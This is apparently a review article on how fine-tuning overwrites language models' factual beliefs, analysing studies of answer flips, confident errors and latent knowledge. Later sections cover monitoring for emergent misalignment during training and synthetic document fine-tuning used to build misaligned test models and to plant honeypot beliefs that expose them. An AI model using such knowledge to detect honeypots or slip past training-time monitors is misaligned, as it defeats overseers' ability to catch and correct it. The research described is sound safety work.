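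Results for the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that the facts differed widely, so frequency matching describes the overall count better than it describes any single fact. Churina and colleagues averaged the true answer's logit minus the false answer's over all 52 questions. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would have a difference of 2.2 with 10% false documents, 0 with 50% and −2.2 with 90%. At the end of training, the averages were between 3 and 4 for the 10% run, −1.5 for the 50% run and −4.5 for the 90% run. In the 10% run, the standard deviation across questions was also 3 to 4, so the difference was probably negative for some facts and far above zero for others.

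Churina and colleagues interpret the steady share of ambiguous answers as evidence that training replaced one answer with another without making the models less certain. But this category isn't a good test of certainty. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Paris and Marseille is as uncertain between them as it can be, yet all its answers would count as unambiguous.

### When the answers flipped

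Churina and colleagues describe long plateaus with a stable preference, followed by rapid flips to the false answer, across model sizes and shares of false documents. When the model was trained only on false documents, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. They estimate this as roughly 100,000 tokens, but at their stated 1,024 tokens per step, it would be about a million, or somewhat less if short documents left part of each sequence empty. At four sequences per step, the model had seen each fact about 77 times by then.

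They suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold and then quickly takes over, but their measurements don't establish this. They normally evaluated the models after every tenth of the run, or about every 1,200 steps, with extra checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and 300 and around the first flip. The first regular checkpoint is therefore close to where the shift became visible.

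Some answers had flipped well before then. At step 100, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on false documents answered that 5 × 6 is 25. The learning rate was still rising, as it did for the first 200 steps.

### How the same change can look gradual or sudden

Churina and colleagues classified each fact only by whether its gap was above or below zero. Like greedy decoding, this can make a smooth change look sudden. If a fact's gap shrinks from 6 to 0.1 over several thousand steps, its classification doesn't change, but a further small drop to below zero counts as a flip.

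Scores that require several things to be right at once can exaggerate the change further. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives sᵏ as the probability of getting all k parts of an answer right when each part is correct with probability s. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of four digits right gets the whole number right about 6% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole number right about 66% of the time.

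Ren and Wu (2026), in *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?*, measured both the gap and the answers during a short training run. They first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model small sets of invented facts, each set naming a drink, a fruit, a colour and a type of music. They then changed one fact and trained the model on the updated set for 32 steps, checking its answers to differently worded questions at six points. The figures below are for one of their main conditions, which had 192 test answers.

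| Step | Median log-likelihood gap | Old answer's probability relative to the new one's | Answers still giving the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | about 15,000 times | not given |
| 8 | 2.9 | about 18 times | 174 of 192 |
| 32 | not given | not given | 0 of 192 |

By step 8, the median gap had shrunk by 70%, but the answers had barely improved. Most of the change in the answers came over the next eight steps. In 138 of the 192 cases, step 16 was the first check at which the model answered all four questions correctly and continued to do so at every later check.

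This is the clearest evidence that a gradual change in probabilities can produce a sudden change in answers, but Ren and Wu used only four sets of invented facts. The model had also learned the old answers through fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to replace than facts from pretraining.

The starting gap did not determine which model flipped first. Before the test, Ren and Wu had repeatedly changed and restored facts in the model described above. They had trained a comparison model mostly on an unchanging set. Its median gap started higher, at 11.4, but the new answer was already ahead by step 8. The two-answer example, in which a larger gap always takes longer to close, leaves out this effect of earlier training.

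Averaging over many facts has the opposite effect and can turn sudden changes into a smooth curve. In the two-answer example, the step at which the answer flipped depended on its starting probability. If hundreds of facts had different starting probabilities, their answers would therefore flip at different steps, and the share of new answers would rise steadily.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) report a similar curve in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match 800 medical terms to their catalogue numbers, such as "ataxia" to HP:0001251. After each of 20 epochs, or passes through the data, they recorded which terms the model matched correctly for the first time. The share of terms learned rose steadily from 2.8% to 71.9%, although the greedy answer for any one term was either right or wrong.

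Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded only the first correct answer, so a term still counted as learned if the model later got it wrong, and their curve could never fall. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) also tracked forgetting in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They trained three models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places, and asked ten questions about each person or place after every epoch. The training loss fell steadily, but recall rose and fell. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, recall reached 49% after two epochs under the most successful methods and then declined.

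Mousavi and colleagues also report that models repeatedly learned and forgot the same people and places. They counted a person or place as learned when its average recall reached 60%, so small changes around that level could produce some of these cycles. But the threshold can't explain all the instability, because the average recall itself also rose and fell.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. In the two-answer example, checkpoints at steps 0 and 20 would show the probability of "450" jumping from 0.01 to 0.81. Wide spacing can also hide changes that reverse. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that the log-probability of a fact rose immediately after the model trained on it, then fell until the next exposure. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would show the long-term trend but miss most of these rises and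 falls. They would also miss the temporary collapse in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), where accuracy on older facts reached its lowest point between steps 34 and 100 and then recovered.

A jump can also be real, meaning that the network's internal workings or its probabilities change much faster than before. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examined BERT, an older language model, as it learned grammatical structure. A sharp rise remained when the researchers replaced a right-or-wrong score with the amount of attention the model gave to the correct word. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) likewise found a turning point in the probability that models gave to correct exam answers during pretraining, though another continuous measure, the Brier score, had already been improving before that point.

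These two experiments concern how models gain new abilities rather than how they replace one answer with another. They show that sudden change can be real, but not how often it happens to single facts. In *Layer of Truth*, the run with 50% false documents suggests gradual drift. The average difference between the logits of the true and false answers was about −0.6 halfway through and −1.5 at the end.

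### Measurements that could settle the question

To separate these explanations, researchers need the gap for each fact at closely spaced checkpoints, as well as the model's answers.

| Possible explanation | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hides sudden changes | The gap for each fact separately | Individual gaps fall sharply, but at different steps |
| A threshold makes gradual change look sudden | The gap during an apparent plateau | The gap shrinks steadily while the answer stays the same |
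| Checkpoints are too far apart | The gap every few steps around the flip | Intermediate values fill in the apparent jump |
| The change really is sudden | The gap every few steps, at a constant learning rate | The gap stays flat and then falls within a few steps |

The constant learning rate matters because a change in the rate can produce a plateau. Churina and colleagues raised the rate at the start of each run and then lowered it gradually until the end. Late in the run, each step moved the weights less, so a plateau there doesn't necessarily mean the model had settled on an answer.

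Repeating a run with different random seeds would also help. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed and found that results on an addition task fell into clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. Averaging such runs could give a moderate score that almost none of the models had.

Another test is to reverse the training. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data among its measures. Researchers could train one model until it answers Paris and another until it answers Marseille, then train both on the same evenly mixed documents. Under frequency matching, both models should end up giving each answer a probability near 0.5. If each model kept its original answer however long training continued, that would be evidence of a real threshold between two stable states.

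### Where the change appears in the network

Churina and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models using the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to the hidden state at an earlier layer to estimate the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36 when at least half the documents were false. When all the documents were false, the average logit difference at the last layer was −7.3.

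The layer at which the false answer overtook the true one varied by fact. For the question about a striped relative of the horse, the false answer "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9. For the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until layer 26.

The logit lens shows where a preference becomes visible but not what causes it, so Churina and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the same question through the original model and the retrained one, then replaced the retrained model's hidden state at one layer with the original's. Patching made the true answer at least as probable as the false one for up to 56.8% of the false answers. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19 to 24 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It helped less when the preference for the false answer was stronger.

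These results don't show that training changed only the late layers. Churina and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last position of the question. A replacement near the top of the network passes through few of the retrained layers before it reaches the output, so it is likely to have a strong effect whichever layers training changed. The logit lens has a similar bias, because early hidden states often don't yet correspond clearly to words. Even in the run with 10% false documents, the average preference for the true answers was strongest in the late layers, where the answer takes its final form whether it is true or false.

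### A changed belief or a damaged model?

Churina and colleagues gave each retrained model a question and the model's own false answer, then asked it to explain the answer. Up to about step 300, many of the explanations were fluent. The 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has an atomic number of 4 because it has four protons. After about 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations often stopped making sense. When asked to justify Marseille as the capital of France, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote about planning a long weekend there and asked for tips on local markets.

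The two stages overlap. One 7-billion-parameter model was already repeating "5 × 6 = 25" at step 300. Another, trained with only 10% false documents, produced fragments of the word "estivation" at step 1,131. Text like the travel post resembles the social media posts in the training documents, so the models may have been following instructions less and reverting to the style of their latest training data.

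Benchmark scores also indicate damage. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options, so guessing gives about 0.25. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529 and the 7-billion-parameter model 0.579. Their lowest scores during training were much worse, but those lows hardly depended on the share of false documents.

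| Model | HellaSwag score before training | Lowest score with 10% false documents | Lowest score with 100% false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.579 | 0.296 | 0.290 |

Churina and colleagues blame the false data for this decline. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for the same length of time without false documents, and describe its decline as modest and more gradual. But late in training its score had fallen by 0.15 to 0.17, to between about 0.36 and 0.38, which is close to the lowest scores of the models trained on false documents. For the smaller model, at least, much of the damage seems to come from long training on a narrow set of documents, whether or not they are true. The researchers ran no such control for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell further.

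Scores on HH-RLHF, a dataset used to test whether models prefer the more helpful and harmless of two responses, barely changed. That isn't very reassuring, because the models scored only about 0.49 before training, roughly what they would get by guessing.

The long, narrow training harmed the models' other abilities, but the content of the documents changed which answers they gave. With 10% false documents, the models did just as badly on HellaSwag but gave false answers only 5 to 9% of the time, compared with over 55% when at least 90% of the documents were false.

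The early checkpoints show the changed preference most clearly, because the models could still write coherent explanations. But those explanations are limited evidence of belief, since the prompt supplied the false answer and a model may be able to justify an answer it would never have chosen. Researchers could check this by asking the original model to explain the same false answers. To measure damage, they could track the gaps for facts that the training documents never mention. If those gaps also shrink, the training is damaging knowledge it wasn't meant to change.

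### Monitoring changes in behaviour

Researchers have found similar patterns when fine-tuning changes a model's behavior rather than the facts it states. Training on harmful material about one subject, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked this effect in Qwen2.5-7B by saving a checkpoint every two training steps. They trained the model on medical or mathematical data with no, mild or strong harmful content, and used another language model to score its answers for hallucination, malice and coherence.

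In the medical runs with harmful content, hallucination rose from step 2 and malicious answers appeared at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4% of training. Park and colleagues therefore propose hallucination as an early warning and say it appears 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers. But the onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart, which is six or seven checkpoints with a checkpoint every two steps, so a developer might have much less time to respond than they suggest. Checkpoints saved only at every tenth of the run would not show which change came first.

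Hallucination would also raise false alarms. In the mathematical runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 out of 100 while malicious answers stayed close to zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that hallucination scores increased with any fine-tuning, harmful or harmless. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points to one harmless cause. Teaching a model new facts lowered its accuracy on other facts it had known by about 15 percentage points, while training it only on facts it already knew left accuracy stable. A rise in hallucination is therefore a reason to run more specific tests, but doesn't by itself show that a model is becoming malicious.

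Those tests should include a measure of coherence. In the medical runs, coherence fell by 25% on the prompts designed to reveal malice, so training may have damaged the model, which is also a possibility for the late checkpoints in *Layer of Truth*. Another option is to examine the model's activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and tracks activations along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and sycophancy.

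*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether stopping training early would help, which Park and colleagues did not. The researchers trained models to write insecure code and looked for the last checkpoint before broader misbehaviour appeared, which usually fell between steps 8 and 24. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had by then reached at least 90% of its final performance on the coding task. The researchers found this checkpoint by comparing each model with a counterpart trained on secure code. A developer who wanted to stop in time would therefore need a similar comparison model and frequent tests from the first few steps.

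## Which existing beliefs are hardest to change?

When Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on documents, 10% of which were false, the false answer probably overtook the true one for some facts, while for others the true answer kept a wide lead. An obvious explanation is that the model was more confident in some true answers than in others. In the two-answer example, each extra nine in the old answer's probability added about five training steps to the number needed to replace it, so the answers a model is most confident in should last longest.

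Results from experiments on real models appear to conflict. One study reports that confident errors resist correction, while another reports that beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 change more than those in between.

### Errors that survive fine-tuning

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on the examples used to fine-tune them. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option, and sampled the model's choice five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly less than 20% of the time, which with five samples means never. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were still unlearned after the training loss had levelled off.

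Xue and colleagues propose several causes, including conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. To find conflicts, they gave the original model the same questions and flagged a confident error if

P(y | x) > T and y ≠ y_SFT

Here x is the question, y is the model's answer, y_SFT is the answer in the fine-tuning data, and T is a threshold. They don't give the value of T, although it largely determines how many errors count as confident. They found that between 9.3% and 15.2% of the examples in four datasets conflicted with the model's earlier beliefs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found high-confidence errors in only 0.2% to 0.5% of 22,267 factual queries to pretrained models, but these errors became much more common after the models were further trained as assistants.

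To correct the confident errors, Xue and colleagues collected reliable documents on the same subjects, mixed them with general text, continued pretraining on the mixture and then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on the four datasets rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points for two Qwen and two Llama 2 models. The share of conflicting examples fell by about a quarter, for example from 12.3% to 8.8% for the smaller Qwen model on science questions, so most conflicts remained.

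These results are only indirect evidence that confidence makes an error harder to correct. A direct test would give confident and hesitant errors the same training and compare how many of each survive, but Xue and colleagues did not run one. The remedy also combines extra training with extra information. They separated the two for knowledge the model lacked, but report no such comparison for confident errors. For the missing knowledge, increasing fine-tuning from two passes to ten raised their measure of learned medical knowledge from 65.3% to only 66.8%, while continued pretraining raised it to 82.1%.

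Applying the remedy to OLMo2-7B lowered its scores on all six general benchmarks, by between 1.2 and 8.1%. The more fine-tuning data conflicted with the pretraining text for a benchmark, the larger the drop, without exception. But the benchmarks with more conflicts also tended to involve more missing knowledge, and six benchmarks are too few to tell which of the two caused the drops.

### Statements that moved the most

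*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Its author used LoRA to train Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each on 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents about one of three false claims. The documents covered wrong instructions for baking cakes (such as using frozen butter in the batter), the discovery of a new dwarf planet, or the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location.

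The author measured beliefs with a truth probe. Its direction w is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and its reading for a new statement with activations a is

σ(w · a)

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. After training on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the probe classified an average of 93.5% of other kinds of statement correctly in the 8-billion-parameter model.

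For each false claim, the author tested 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated controls. For the dwarf planet claim, for example, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. Belief rose most in related statements with low priors and fell most in negations with high priors. Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.67 between prior and shift for the related statements and −0.39 for the negations. The controls showed no systematic trend. The author concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

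### How far a belief moves and where it ends up

Xue and colleagues measured whether the model ended up with the right answer, while the forum post measured how far each reading moved. A belief can move a long way and still be wrong, as the post's results for the three false claims themselves show. This table's last column, which is not from the post, converts the rounded readings to log-odds.

| False claim | Model size | Reading before | Reading after | Change | Change in log-odds |
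|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.80 | +0.53 | 2.4 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | 0.09 | 0.47 | +0.38 | 2.2 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 | 0.99 | +0.05 | 1.8 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.94 | +0.09 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.89 | +0.21 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.54 | 3.2 |

In the larger model, the reading for the cake claim rose by 0.38 but stayed below 0.5. The reading for the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09 and finished at 0.94. The model's view of cakes was therefore easier to change if we measure the size of the rise, but harder if we measure the final reading.

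The choice of scale matters too. The largest change in probability is about eleven times the smallest, but the largest change in log-odds is only about three times the smallest. The dwarf planet's rise from 0.94 to 0.99 looks trivial as a probability, yet it cuts the odds against the claim to about a sixth. (Rounding makes this figure uncertain, because a small error near 1 greatly alters the log-odds.)

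The two-answer example produces both of the supposedly conflicting findings. The next table shows the result of ten identical training steps from four starting points.

| Starting probability of the new answer | Probability after ten steps | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | +0.014 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | +0.33 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | 0.4 |

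New answers that started out less likely rose more in log-odds, because each update is proportional to the model's error. The least likely answer still finished furthest from becoming the model's top answer. In probability, the answer that started at 0.01 rose the most, and the one that started at 0.0001 barely changed. A researcher could therefore use the same run to argue that confident beliefs are the least or the most resistant, depending on whether they measure change in log-odds or probability.

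Part of Xue and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. They sorted the unlearned examples by cause and attributed 13.2% to conflict with pretraining. This time they identified conflict using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. They required a value above 0.3, so in these cases training had changed the model's predictions considerably, but the model still chose the wrong option.

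The studies also tested different kinds of statement. Every example in Xue and colleagues' analysis had a correct answer in the training data, so each pass pushed the model towards that answer. The forum post's correlations concern statements that the documents never made, so any effect on them had to carry over from the trained claim, and often it didn't. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average reading for related statements fell slightly for cakes (−0.02) and the dwarf planet (−0.06), although the author expected both to rise.

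A probe reading also doesn't measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If the reading for a true statement falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the model may still give the same answers. The post therefore doesn't show that confident answers are easy to overturn, even for the related statements.

### Could the pattern be an artefact?

Some of the correlation could come from the limits of the scale. A reading of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, while a reading of 0.20 can rise by up to 0.80. If training pushes all the related statements upwards, those with low priors will rise the most, and if it pushes all the negations downwards, those with high priors will fall the most. Log-odds have no such limits, and the post plots priors against shifts on that scale, but it doesn't specify which scale its correlations use. The unrelated controls can't show whether this happened, because they had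 no common direction of movement, so a limit at either end would not have produced a trend among them.

Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. A statement may have an extreme reading partly because of a quirk in its wording. If training changes how the network represents the statement, the quirk may stop affecting the reading, which will then tend to be less extreme. The shift is the later reading minus the earlier one, so anything that inflated the earlier reading makes the shift more negative.

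We can estimate the size of this effect. If the readings have the same spread before and after training, and the two sets have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between prior and shift is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ at 0.7, this gives −0.39, the average for the negations. To reach −0.67, ρ would have to be only 0.1, which means that the readings before training would say almost nothing about those afterwards. A smaller spread after training would also do it. If the spread shrank by a quarter, a ρ of 0.6 would give about −0.68. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it is only a rough guide to Spearman's.)

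In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's readings for the controls barely changed, which is evidence against an artefact that affects every statement equally. But regression to the mean may affect some statements more than others. A probe always gives the same reading on an unchanged network, so the effect can occur only where training has changed the activations. Training may have changed them much more for statements about cakes than for statements about sloths, in which case regression to the mean could affect only the statements about cakes.

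The readings did change for another set of unrelated statements in the post. This set consists of 40 simple truths and falsehoods, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The average readings below are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
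| False claim about cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False claim about a dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False claim about mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel booking conversations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false claims made true and false statements less separable, and the effect remained when the author trained a new probe on the changed model. The two sets of conversations had no such effect. However, the mathematics problems reduced the difference by 0.13, more than the false claim about cakes did. Unfamiliar or specialised text may therefore be enough to cause the effect, although the author concludes that exposure to false facts was specifically responsible.

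The contrast between true and false statements also shrank in different ways in the two models. In the larger model, readings for true statements fell while readings for false ones hardly changed. In the smaller model, readings for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while true statements stayed between 0.92 and 0.96. A general weakening of the probe's signal could therefore explain some of the related statements' movement towards the middle, without any change specific to cakes or planets.

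Wording each statement in two ways would remove most of the doubt. Researchers could measure the prior with the first wording and the shift with the second, so a quirk in one wording would not affect both measurements. They could also train a comparison model on accurate documents about the same subject, such as ordinary cake recipes.

An experiment at Google DeepMind avoids the problem. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords. One text, for example, gave "vermilion" as the colour most associated with joy. Before training, they measured the keyword's probability in the text. Afterwards, they measured how much more likely the keyword had become in other prompts, such as one about the colour of sand. The 110 texts for each keyword shared the same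 starting probabilities on those other prompts, so a quirk in those probabilities could not create the correlation between the two measurements.

The less probable the keyword had been in the training text, the more it spread to other prompts. The spread was clear when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and very small otherwise. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It supports the idea that surprising text has larger effects, but it concerns the prior of the trained claim, while the forum post's correlations concern the priors of the related statements.

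### Facts that a model half knows

When a question has only two possible answers, the probability of the old answer determines the probability of the new one. Real questions have many possible answers, so the two probabilities can vary separately. Suppose one model gives a wrong temperature a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.01, while another gives its most likely wrong temperature only 0.05 but the right one 0.0001. The log-likelihood gap between the two answers is 4.5 in the first model and 6.2 in the second. If the logits can be adjusted freely and the learning rate is 0.25, the right answer becomes the most likely one after about 12 steps in the confident model and about 24 in the uncertain one.

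Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested whether such traces of the right answer matter. Before teaching their Llama model the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms, they sampled 50 answers for each term at temperature 1. If at least one was correct, they classed the model as having latent knowledge of the term, even if its greedy answer was wrong. The test can miss latent knowledge, since a correct number with a probability of 0.01 would appear in 50 samples only about 40% of the time.

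They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death or recovery. Here the event was the model's first correct greedy answer for a term, and time was measured in passes through the training data. The hazard is the rate at which the model learns the terms it has not yet learned. A hazard ratio of 2 means that the model learns one group of terms at twice the rate of another, other measured factors being equal.

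The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn terms for which it had latent knowledge, and 11.4 to learn the rest. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. When at least 10% of the original samples for a term were correct, the model needed only one pass on average, compared with 3.4 when the share was lower but not zero. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi treat this as an average over the run because the ratio changed during training.

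Latent knowledge mattered even for facts outside the training set. In a second experiment, the model was trained on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions, and another 400 were withheld. The model initially got 379 of the withheld terms wrong, and 22 of those became correct at some point. Latent knowledge raised the rate of these corrections nearly fourteenfold, though the confidence interval is wide (4-fold to 43-fold) because there were so few.

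Latent knowledge had no detectable effect on whether the model kept answers that were already right. The model had correctly matched 43 of the gene terms before training, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point in the run. Being in the training set cut a term's hazard of becoming wrong by about 90%. However, the test had little chance of detecting an effect of latent knowledge. An answer that is already the model's first choice will usually turn up in 50 samples, so the model probably had latent knowledge of almost all 43 terms, and there were few terms without it to compare against. The confidence interval for latent knowledge's hazard ratio is wide, from 0.16 to 4.65.

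A single wrong answer counted as degradation, even if the model recovered at the next checkpoint. The model may also have kept traces of the lost answers, since *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that facts a model got wrong after twenty later updates were still detectable in its log-probabilities.

### Confidence, partial knowledge and frequency

The argument that confident beliefs are harder to change rests more on the mathematics of training than on direct experiments. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) does report that models need many training steps to overcome overconfident wrong predictions before they can learn new facts, and that they lose existing knowledge in the meantime. But Ren and Wu's comparison of two models suggests that earlier training can matter more than the size of the initial gap.

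Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, suggest why correcting a confident error might do more damage than filling a gap in the model's knowledge. They looked for training tokens to which the model gave low probability while concentrating its probability on something else. General abilities declined much less when they excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. They attribute the damage from these tokens to unusually large gradients. At the logits, the model's raw output scores, the gradient from a confident error is at most about 1.4 times as large as the gradient from an error made with widely spread probabilities, so most of any larger difference must arise in earlier layers.

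The model's confidence in an old answer may also affect how long a new one lasts. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* that claims contradicting common knowledge survived more than 10,000 steps of unrelated training, while unremarkable or scrambled versions with the same keywords faded much faster. They used only five contradictory claims, so the finding is tentative. Implausibility can also be a disadvantage, since Anthropic found that only the most plausible implanted claims passed its hardest probe tests.

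There is stronger evidence that models learn a new answer more easily when they already partly know it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model learned terms with latent knowledge faster, even after controlling for several measures of frequency. It also learned terms with more latent knowledge faster than those with less, but that comparison did not control for frequency. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) likewise found that models learn examples containing unknown facts slowly, and Xue and colleagues attributed more of their unlearned examples to missing knowledge (18.7%) than to conflict (13.2%). None of these studies assigned partial knowledge at random, so some other property of the facts could make them both easier to learn and more likely to be partly known already. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested only one model, using arbitrary catalogue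 numbers.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the effect of frequency in a controlled experiment. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as the others, and then trained the models to stop answering questions about the people in them. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. When asked to complete a biography instead, the smallest model still did about 20 percentage points better on the people it had seen more often.

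Since the biographies were invented, the frequent ones were no more famous or plausible than the rest. Frequent real facts were also harder to remove from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, though differences in fame or plausibility could play a part there. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent answer, its performance on true-or-false questions about that answer stayed at 99% or more. One exception in the biography experiment was training the models to reply "I don't know", which left their ability to complete the biographies almost intact for both groups.

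Krishnan and colleagues removed facts rather than replacing them, so their experiment doesn't establish how much longer a frequent fact would take to replace. It also matters what researchers count, because a common word can be part of a rare fact. In the OLMo experiment, they counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the frequency of a medical term in published articles did not predict how fast the model learned its catalogue number, but the frequency of the number itself did, with a hazard ratio of 1.44.

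## Does a new answer mean that the old belief has gone?

Once the cake model answers 450 °F, it may have lost the old figure (replacement), or it may hold both and give one or the other depending on the prompt (coexistence). Researchers can't tell these apart by asking a plain question, so they need harder tests. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), because the safety researchers who use it need implanted beliefs that persist when challenged.

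### Why safety researchers implant beliefs

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses for giving a model false beliefs. Researchers who deliberately build a misaligned model to study dangerous behaviour may need it to hold particular beliefs about itself or its situation. Developers could replace a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject with errors, making the model less useful to people who want to do harm. They could also set a trap, known as a honeypot, by giving a misaligned model a false belief that leads it to reveal its misalignment. Finally, a misaligned model with false beliefs about a laboratory's security would be easier to monitor.

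Wang and colleagues tested two of these uses. Models trained on incorrect information about hazardous subjects almost always repeated it, even when prompts were designed to get round their safeguards. In the honeypot experiment, implanted beliefs led misaligned models to take actions that researchers could detect. The technique also works for content that developers want a model to absorb for its own sake. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it uses SDF to help align its assistant Claude, with documents that fit Claude's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave.

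A model working on a long task may find evidence against an implanted claim, reason about it and drop the claim. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that fits the claim in many different contexts.

### How the documents change the model

SDF begins with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake model's world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450 °F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description supplies supporting details and consequences that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed a different law.

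A language model then extracts the key facts from this description. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, turns these into specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea and revises them. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

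Six months later, Slocum and colleagues changed the training to stop models from bringing up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Asking such a model what false information it had recently learned could also lead it to mention the claim. But asking what *true* information it had learned did so about as often, so the claim came up because the subject had become too prominent, not because the model secretly doubted it.

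As a remedy, they mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages with the 40,000 synthetic documents and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The training program masks the marker, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to write the marker but still sees it while predicting the rest of the document. The model can then learn to expect text about cakes at 450 °F after the marker and ordinary text elsewhere.

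Slocum and colleagues then trained a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, usually at rank 64. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, totaled about 20 million tokens per claim, and cost about $80 to generate.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, mostly one at a time and mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model learned in pretraining.

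| Category | Number of claims | Example | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
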